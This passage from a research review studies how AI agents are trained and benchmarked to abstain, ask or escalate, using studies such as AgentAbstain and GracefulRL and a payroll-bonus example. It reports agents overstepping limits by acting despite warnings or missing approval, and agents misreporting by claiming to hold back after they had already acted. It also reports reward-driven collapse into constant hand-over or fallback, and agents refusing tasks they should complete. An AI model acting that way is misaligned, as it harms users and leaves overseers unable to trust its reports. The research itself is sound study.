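It is also unclear how much the choice of response contributed. A schedule that intervened about as often, but always with the same kind of move, scored 0.020 less than SURE-Act, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.004 to 0.044. Noise in the training data may be part of the reason. When Liu and colleagues repeated the forced moves, the best one changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

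The controller chose to ask the user a question in only 0.36% of decisions. To test whether it could recognize when a question was needed, Liu and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of situations in which the same fact was missing. In one version a tool could return the fact, and in the other only the user knew it. The controller preferred searching in both versions of all 24 pairs. SURE-Act accounts for how serious a mistake would be but not for where the missing information is, while PROUR does the reverse.

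A further experiment shows how easily training can produce an agent that always hands over. On tasks from τ²-bench, the controllers had the option of handing the task to a person, and they chose it in all 6,771 decisions. Liu and colleagues traced this to the scoring. They had cut each run short after a fixed number of turns, and the benchmark gave zero to any run that had not ended naturally. Handing over ended the run at once, so it was the only move that could score above zero.

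### An order for the checks

An agent needs to consider where the answer can be found and how much harm a mistake could do. It also needs separate tests for ability and permission, which neither system detects. The procedure below combines these requirements with the findings on each kind of uncertainty, but none of the studies has tested it as a whole.

The agent first considers the specific action it is about to take. If a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, as with a draft, it can act and tell the user what it assumed. Otherwise it goes through the following steps.

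| Step | What to try first | When to escalate, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent | Read any record that could rule out a reading. If the remaining readings lead to different actions, and a wrong choice would cost more than a question, ask the user | The user cannot answer, or does not reply in time: someone who can decide on the user's behalf |
| 2. Permission | Compare the action with the written rules and recorded approvals. Decline if the rules forbid it | The rules don't cover the case, or a required approval is missing: the person with that authority, without further searching |
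| 3. State | Read the live record, and retry a failed read a few times | The record stays unavailable, or two records conflict and no rule says which one counts: whoever keeps the records |
| 4. Missing knowledge | Search an official source | The sources are silent or disagree, and the possible answers lead to different actions: an expert on the subject |
| 5. Ability | Look at results on similar past cases, and use a dedicated tool if there is one | A tool is missing, or the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of a review: a stronger solver or a reviewer |
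| 6. Final check | Read the state again, and compare the approval with the exact action | The state has changed in a way the agent cannot explain, or the approval no longer matches: the person responsible for that record or approval |

The agent should settle the user's intent first because the other steps depend on it, but it should read the relevant records before asking. PROUR would instead ask which Sarah the user means as soon as the interpretations disagreed, even if the retention agreements would have ruled one of them out. Its question writer is instructed not to ask the user for data that tools can return, but the formula does not test whether tools can return it.

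The agent seeks permission early because a forbidden payment makes the remaining work pointless, and because an approver may take hours to reply. It can continue with the other steps while it waits. The amount may depend on the tax rule and the calculation, so the agent often cannot get final approval at this point and has to compare the approval with the finished payment in step 6. It reads the ledger twice, first to avoid calculating a bonus that somebody has already paid, and again just before paying.

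In two cases, the agent should go back to an earlier step or leave the sequence. If it has every record it asked for and still cannot choose between two amounts, it should treat the problem as one of ability and move to step 5. If it cannot tell whether a payment went through, it should check and then hand over, as described earlier.

The person who receives a hand-off needs enough information to decide what to do. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the hand-off to describe what the agent attempted, which condition it could not meet and what the person has to decide. Agents do not reliably provide this unprompted. When the seven models in their test had no abstention policy, Claude Opus 4.6 named the specific missing item in 96% of its stops, GPT-4o in 80% and Llama 3.1 8B in 49%, as judged by another language model. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also recommend logging every stop, with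 the time, the blocked tool, the unmet condition, the user's message, what the agent did about it and how that turned out. Without such an entry, an operator may be unable to tell a justified stop from a crash.

For Sarah's bonus, a useful message to the finance director might be: "I have prepared a $1,900 retention bonus for Sarah in legal. The ledger shows no earlier payment. Employer payroll tax brings the cost to $2,045, and I can't tell from the rule whether the department head's $2,000 limit includes that tax. Do you approve this payment? Payroll closes at 5 p.m. on Friday, and I will not pay before you reply."

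## Which kinds abstention training covers

The payroll agent can send the finance director that message only if it recognises that it lacks approval. Developers already have methods for training a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. If the same training also made an agent stop when it hasn't read a ledger or lacks an approval, they would not have to train for each kind of uncertainty separately. Most of the evidence on whether the training carries over in this way is indirect.

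### What the training label records

Abstention training usually labels each response by whether it matched a reference answer. Such labels can help an agent with a given kind of uncertainty only if someone can write the reference answer in advance, the prompt contains some sign of the problem, and "I don't know" is a reasonable reply.

| Kind | Can somebody write a reference answer? | Does a single prompt contain a sign of the problem? | Is "I don't know" a reasonable reply? |
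|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Yes | Yes, because the model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to vary | Yes, if a search finds nothing |
| State | Only for one system at one moment | Rarely, because the sign is in a record the agent has not read | No, the agent should check the record |
| Intent | No, because users want different things | Sometimes: a missing amount is visible, a second Sarah is not | No, the agent should ask |
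| Ability | Yes, if a program or person can grade the work | Partly, because a long task may go wrong at a step nobody foresaw | Partly, because the agent should also say which step it cannot do |
| Permission | Yes, but it usually covers the result and not who approved it | Only if the prompt includes the rules and the approvals | No, the agent should seek approval |

The label records that an answer was wrong, but not why. Models usually get trivia questions wrong because they lack a fact, and competition maths problems wrong because they lack the skill. Developers use the same rewards for both, so the training on logic puzzles and maths described earlier already trained models to abstain when they lacked the skill, at least for single answers. But a model that gives the same reply in both cases does not learn which kind of help it needs.

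No fixed label works for state uncertainty, because identical requests can need different actions. An agent asked about a ledger it has not seen should read the ledger if it has access, but a model could learn to say "I don't know" whenever it gets such a question.

For permission, the label can be misleading. Suppose the agent handles 100 bonus requests, 10 of which nobody has approved, and calculates the correct amount for 95. A grader that compares each payment with the correct amount will mark 95% as right. With a penalty of L = 3, acting scores better on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 75%, so this training would encourage the agent to make all 100 payments, including the 10 unapproved ones.

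Developers could fix this by having the grader count any unapproved payment as an error, even if the amount is correct. They would need a simulated company in which the grader has a record of who approved what, and the same request is approved in some runs but not in others. The agent would also need a way to look up approvals, or it could not tell those runs apart. The obstacle is therefore the work of building such environments, not the reward formula.

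### From maths problems to other unanswerable questions

A model trained on labels for one kind of uncertainty might still learn something that applies to another. Researchers have tested this mainly with text questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and groups them by six reasons a model should abstain. The table shows one interpretation of how those reasons match the five kinds of uncertainty.

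| Reason to abstain | What it means | Nearest of the five kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | None, because no reference source could supply it |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Missing knowledge |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Missing knowledge, with some resemblance to state |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | None |
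| Underspecified context | The text lacks a detail that the answer depends on | State or intent, depending on who has the detail |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user wants | Intent |

The benchmark doesn't cover uncertainty about permission or ability. It counts a hard maths problem with a definite answer as answerable, so it penalises a model for declining the problem even if the model would have got it wrong.

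Kirichenko and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but their analysis of training stages is still useful. They followed Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, through fine-tuning on example responses, training on preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. Overall, this training made the model abstain on a larger share of unanswerable questions, except those with underspecified context. The reinforcement learning stage reduced abstention.

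Two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning also abstained 24% less, on average, than similar models without that training. They often invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning included doubts. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading.

Underspecified context is the closest of the six reasons to an agent's uncertainty about state. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give, with a prescription for 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A chat model has to ask for the weight, while an agent at the veterinary practice could look it up. A model that had learned to abstain here would therefore still need to learn when to check instead.

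In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to abstain on maths and then tested one of them on AbstentionBench. Their method, GracefulRL, gives a reward of 1 for a success, c for a fallback (a safe alternative such as saying "I don't know") and 0 for an error. This is the earlier reward on a different scale, with c equal to L/(1 + L), so c = 0.8 corresponds to a penalty of 4.

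Training on the average of these rewards often collapsed into constant fallback, as in the experiments described earlier. GracefulRL instead maximises

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log P(no error)

The logarithm of a probability falls steeply as the probability approaches zero, so a model that has almost stopped attempting a question, and therefore almost never succeeds, gets a strong push to attempt it again.

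This objective changes the rule the model learns. If attempts at a question succeed with a fixed chance q, the objective is highest when the model always attempts the question if q is at least c, and attempts it in a share (1 − c)/(1 − q) of cases if q is lower. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the model should attempt the question 40% of the time, whereas under Chow's rule it would never attempt it. An agent trained this way might therefore still attempt some payments that fell below its threshold. In practice, the model is more cautious on hopeless questions, because the training algorithm compares a group of sampled responses and, if none succeeds, rewards only fallbacks.

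The maths results are good evidence that a model can learn to recognise problems it can't solve. Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with five levels of caution, each with its own value of c and its own line in the prompt, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a difficult school maths competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of answers, while successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points. GracefulRL also had more successes and fewer errors than a model trained to state its confidence, with a threshold applied to that confidence afterwards. Mohamadi and colleagues had also found an advantage in training directly on abstention.

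The results on AbstentionBench are harder to interpret. Arora and colleagues used 8,220 questions, of which 3,678 were unanswerable. The average F1 score for abstention was 0.472 at c = 0.2 and 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for a general-purpose model of the same size. However, a model that abstained on every question would score about 0.62 on the combined set, so much of the rise could come from abstaining more often and not from better identifying which questions were unanswerable. The comparison with the general-purpose model is also inexact, because the experimenters looked for an exact phrase in one model's answers and used a language model to judge the other's.

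The average is also a poor measure of abstention for most of the six reasons. Of the 23 subsets that Arora and colleagues assign to a reason, 13 are for underspecified context, 3 for false premises, 2 each for unknown answers, subjective questions and unclear intent, and 1 for stale facts. Several of the 13 are maths or science problems with a condition removed, which closely resemble the training problems. They report results by dataset, not by reason, and the effect of the caution setting varied between datasets. The average is therefore weak evidence that abstention learned from maths carries over to unclear intent, which only two subsets test.

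### Training on questions with something missing

Other developers create unanswerable questions by removing or altering a condition in a complete problem, then reward the model for noticing. The label depends on how they built the question, not on whether the model got it right.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) used this approach to train a 3-billion-parameter model. They wanted the model to abstain and explain what was missing, so they gave most of the reward for the explanation. The table leaves out a separate reward for using the required format.

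| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Not possible | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the explanation correctly identifies what is missing |

If the model is confident that a question has an answer, this reward encourages it to guess, even when the guess is unlikely to be right, because a guess scores at least 0 and "I don't know" loses a point. The model therefore learns to recognise defective questions, but the reward discourages it from saying "I don't know" when it can't answer a sound one. A payroll agent trained only this way might notice that a request gives no amount, yet still guess at a tax rule it had never learned.

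The penalty makes the model decline fewer answerable questions, though also fewer unanswerable ones. On a test set called Abstain-Test, the model trained without the penalty declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions and 36.2% of the answerable ones. With the penalty, it declined 68.1% and 20.4%. The original model had declined only 9.4% of the unanswerable questions and 18.8% of the answerable ones, so the training clearly improved its ability to tell them apart. The trained model correctly explained what was missing in 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%.

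Part of this gain was available without training. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the original model's prompt, one of them unanswerable, it declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions and correctly explained 44.4%. Abstain-Test also draws on the same datasets as the first stage of training. The trained model improved modestly on Abstain-QA, which it had not seen. It declined 40.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 30.0%, and wrongly declined 16.8% of answerable ones, up from 15.3%. Liang and colleagues do not count vague requests as unanswerable, so their work covers missing details and contradictions but not requests with several readings. They also say it is unclear how well the behaviour would transfer to models with tools.

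In *Abstain-R1*, a model has to say "I don't know" before it explains what is missing. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, give more credit to replies that help the user make progress. Their method, ACA-RL, uses these rewards for a problem with a missing condition:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ask for the missing condition | 1.0 |
| Give a formula with the unknown as a variable | 0.6 |
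| Abstain | 0.3 |
| State an assumption and answer on that basis | −0.3 |
| Invent a value without saying so | −1.0 |

A formula can be useful in an agent's draft. If the payroll agent doesn't know how many days of leave Sarah took, it can show the reviewer how the bonus depends on that number. But a payment has to be a single amount, so the agent must find out the number before it pays.

Tong and colleagues compared ACA-RL with training that rewarded only "I don't know" on unanswerable questions. On their benchmark of 274 problems, which gives more credit for asking, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.7 with ACA-RL and 48.7 with the simpler reward. The gap was wider for a 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 57.2 and 49.4. After training only on complete problems, the two models scored 8.7 and 5.3. Abstention appeared early in training, while asking and conditional answers became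 more common gradually, which suggests that abstaining is easier to learn.

The benchmark uses the same categories as the training reward, so we would expect ACA-RL to have some advantage. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they did not train the model on tool use, retrieval or conversations in which it receives an answer to its question.

The fixed ranking would also work poorly for an agent. When a word problem is missing a number, only the person who wrote it can supply that number, so asking is always a good response. But an agent can often look up missing information, as Li and colleagues' labelled decisions showed, so a fixed preference for asking would make it ask people many questions it could answer with its tools.

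### What AgentAbstain tests

None of this shows what happens when a model can act. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 paired tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one version of each task, the agent has everything it needs and should complete the work. In the other, a single change to the request, the tools or the environment means it should refuse or ask for clarification. The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that ignores the content and acts at random can score at most 25%.

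For tasks that would change something, the agent passes the second version only if it takes none of the actions the request called for and says that it is holding back. A program checks its actions, and a language model judges its final message. For tasks that ask only for a report, the result depends only on the final message.

Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy, at 59.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. The benchmark divides the tasks into eight scenarios, and the table below shows the published scores for each scenario, averaged over the 17 models. The last two columns are an interpretation.

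| Scenario | Average paired accuracy | Nearest kind | Where the fit is doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | 51% | Intent | A record may contain the value |
| Ambiguous action, such as "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% | Intent | Little doubt |
| Conflicting constraints | 33% | Intent | Spotting the contradiction may take skill, and no reading of the request can satisfy it |
| High-stakes action without adequate justification | 36% | Permission | The user needs to confirm, but may already have the authority |
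| Insufficient tools | 67% | Ability | Covers missing tools but not unreliable skill |
| Failure of a necessary tool | 56% | State | If the broken tool carries out the action, the problem is ability |
| Conflicting evidence | 28% | State | If the user's own statement is one side of the conflict, the problem may be intent |
| Risk discovered during the task | 55% | Permission | The agent may have misunderstood the state of the system |

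Agents did best when they lacked a tool and worst when two sources disagreed, for example when the user said a meeting was at 2 p.m. but the calendar showed 3 p.m.

The two permission scenarios only partly test permission. In one example, a user asks the agent to post the user's own salary on a company message channel. The agent should check that the user understands the consequences, but nobody else clearly needs to approve. In an example of a risk discovered during the task, the user asks the agent to clean up a folder and the agent finds files marked "CRITICAL – DO NOT DELETE". This is closer to a permission problem because somebody has apparently forbidden the deletion. Neither example tests whether an agent can tell that a department head lacks the authority to approve a bonus.

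None of the eight scenarios in AgentAbstain covers missing factual knowledge or unreliable skill, the kinds of uncertainty that ordinary abstention training addresses most directly. A model could therefore have learned a lot from such training and show little of it on the benchmark. An agent can also pass by either refusing or asking a question, even if it asks the user something that only the finance director could answer.

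All 17 models are general-purpose, and the experiment did not compare versions with and without abstention training. The scores therefore measure how agents behave after whatever training their developers chose, not the effect of abstention training.

### Why stopping is a separate skill

On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act and 59.1% of those in which they should hold back. If success on the two versions of a task were independent, the models would pass both in about 47.6% of pairs (0.806 × 0.591), close to the actual 45.7%.

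Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely passing one version of a pair was correlated with passing the other within each model. The correlation averaged −0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the model always passes both or fails both. They conclude that agents will not learn when to stop just by getting better at solving tasks.

The correlation alone does not fully establish this. Some tasks may make a model hesitant in both versions, so it refuses when it should act and also when it should stop, failing the first and passing the second. That would lower the correlation and could hide a real benefit of capability. Differences between model generations are better evidence. Newer Claude and Gemini models gained 13 and 22 percentage points in holding back correctly, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting but worse at holding back. Capability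 can therefore improve without restraint improving, although the comparison doesn't identify which training changes made the difference.

In scenarios where the warning appeared during the task, the agent had received it in a tool result in 74% of its failures and went ahead anyway, so failing to find the warning was not the main problem. Those agents did not need another lookup, though they may not have understood the warning. In one example from the paper, a model noted a document's "Confidential – Embargoed" label and then produced the protected content. In another, seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory.

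Training on reference answers teaches a model to respond to signs that it is likely to be wrong. Here the sign was in the text the agent had just read, and the agent needed to change its next action in response. A model might be well calibrated on trivia and still fail to make that change.

Abstention also has to happen before the action. Liu, Zhang and colleagues sorted the runs in which the agent should have held back:

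| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Took no forbidden action and said it was holding back | 59.9% |
| Took no forbidden action but did not say it was holding back | 17.8% |
| Neither held back nor said so | 19.7% |
| Said it was holding back, but had already acted or still gave the report | 2.6% |

Judging the agent only by what it said would therefore have credited it with another 2.6% of runs. These cases are rare but serious, because the agent has usually both taken an unwanted action and falsely reassured the user. They were more common with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, at 10.1% and 8.6% of runs in which the task would have changed something. Agents that stopped without saying so did no damage, but a payroll officer would not know that Sarah's bonus was waiting for a decision.

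The agents also did not become more careful when their actions had consequences. In tasks where they should have held back, 63.0% of their messages were refusals or questions when the task would have changed something, and 62.0% were when it only asked for a report. This fits Moon's finding that small models barely responded to a stated threshold. An abstention reward with one fixed penalty would not correct this insensitivity to consequences, because the penalty is the same for a payment as for a draft.

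The benchmark tested each model only once on each task, and its overall scores have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Each scenario has only 30 to 39 pairs. The environments change only when the agent acts, so the benchmark doesn't test cases such as a colleague paying Sarah by hand while the agent is working. Models released since then may do better.

### Training on an agent's own decisions

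Developers can apply the same rewards to a sequence of actions. Arora and colleagues did this with Minesweeper, a puzzle in which the player uncovers squares on a grid and uses the numbers on them to work out where the mines are. Uncovering a mine ends the game and counts as an error, clearing every safe square counts as a success, and running out of turns first counts as a fallback. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on games of 8 turns and tested it on 500 new boards with a limit of 12 turns.

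| Value of a fallback (c) | Success | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no credit for a fallback) | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.5, training on average reward | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows another collapse, in which the model never finished a board and never hit a mine. With GracefulRL at c = 0.5, errors fell by almost two thirds and successes rose. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely kept the model in positions from which it could still win. The model without credit for fallbacks made most of its errors late in the game, when a risky move was the only way left to get any reward. As the payroll deadline approaches, the same could happen to an agent that gets credit only for completed payments.

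The Minesweeper experiment tests ability more than state uncertainty, even though the mines are hidden. The experimenters kept only boards that a program could solve without guessing, so the player could always deduce a safe move from what was visible. Errors on these boards therefore mostly reflect faulty deduction.

The fallback also differs from escalation. The Minesweeper agent can use up its turns by repeatedly uncovering the same square, which does no harm, but nobody learns that the agent is stuck. A payroll agent that learned the same habit might reread the ledger until the deadline passed. AgentAbstain would count that as a failure because the agent never says that it is holding back. To train escalation, developers would have to reward agents for messaging the right person, not just for avoiding damage. Arora and colleagues cite limited computing resources as the reason they did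 not train agents on coding or other long tasks.

Several systems from earlier sections train agents to make decisions that a simple "I don't know" doesn't cover. Suri and colleagues' training for When2Call, Deng and colleagues' clarifier and CLEAT add uncertainty about intent, and PROUR's question writer also adds uncertainty about state. SURE-Act went furthest by penalising irreversible actions that lacked authorisation, but those actions became more common under its training. Penalising unauthorised actions is therefore not enough if the model cannot predict when approval is missing or if the penalty is too small.

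These methods teach an agent to choose between responses, whereas ordinary abstention training teaches only one. They are therefore better suited to uncertainty about state and intent, but they need simulated users, copied environments or labelled decisions, which take far more work to produce than questions with reference answers.

### Coverage by kind

Connecting the two lines of research would require training a model to abstain on text questions, then running it and a copy without that training as agents on paired tasks for all five kinds of uncertainty. *Abstain-R1* and ACA-RL do not make this comparison because their tests involve no tools, and AgentAbstain does not because it includes no copy without the training.

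Paired scores would help show whether the training had only made the agent more reluctant to act. If the two halves of a pair are independent, starting from AgentAbstain's average rates, a ten-point fall in correct actions and a ten-point rise in correct abstentions would raise paired accuracy only from about 47.6% to 48.8%. A much larger rise would mean the agent had become better at telling the versions apart. The test would need more tasks per scenario than AgentAbstain has. With 33 pairs and a paired accuracy near 45%, two independent sets of results could differ by up to about 24 points by chance.

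Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that paired tasks could also serve as training data, since each pair shows an agent when to act and when to hold back. Their program can generate new pairs automatically, which would reduce the cost of labels for state and intent. Someone would first have to write scenarios for permission, in which the person making the request is not the person entitled to approve it.

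The verdicts below concern abstention training on text questions. Ability has two rows because the evidence is much better for single answers than for long tasks.

| Kind | Training signal | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing factual knowledge | A match with a reference answer | Small models learned to decline questions they would probably get wrong, though less reliably on new sources of questions | Covered |
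| Ability, for a single answer | A match with a reference answer | GracefulRL and Reinforced Hesitation cut errors on maths far more than random abstention would | Covered |
| Ability, over a long task | The outcome of the whole run | GracefulRL reduced errors in Minesweeper, but nothing comparable exists for coding or office work in these studies | Unknown |
| Intent | Questions with a condition removed | *Abstain-R1* and ACA-RL improved the response to missing details, but not to requests with several readings | Partly |
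| State | None that stays correct when the system changes | Identical requests can need different actions, and agents often went ahead after reading a warning | Untouched |
| Permission | None, because the grader checks the result and not the approval | AgentAbstain mostly tests confirmation by the user, and a penalty in SURE-Act did not reduce unauthorised actions | Untouched |
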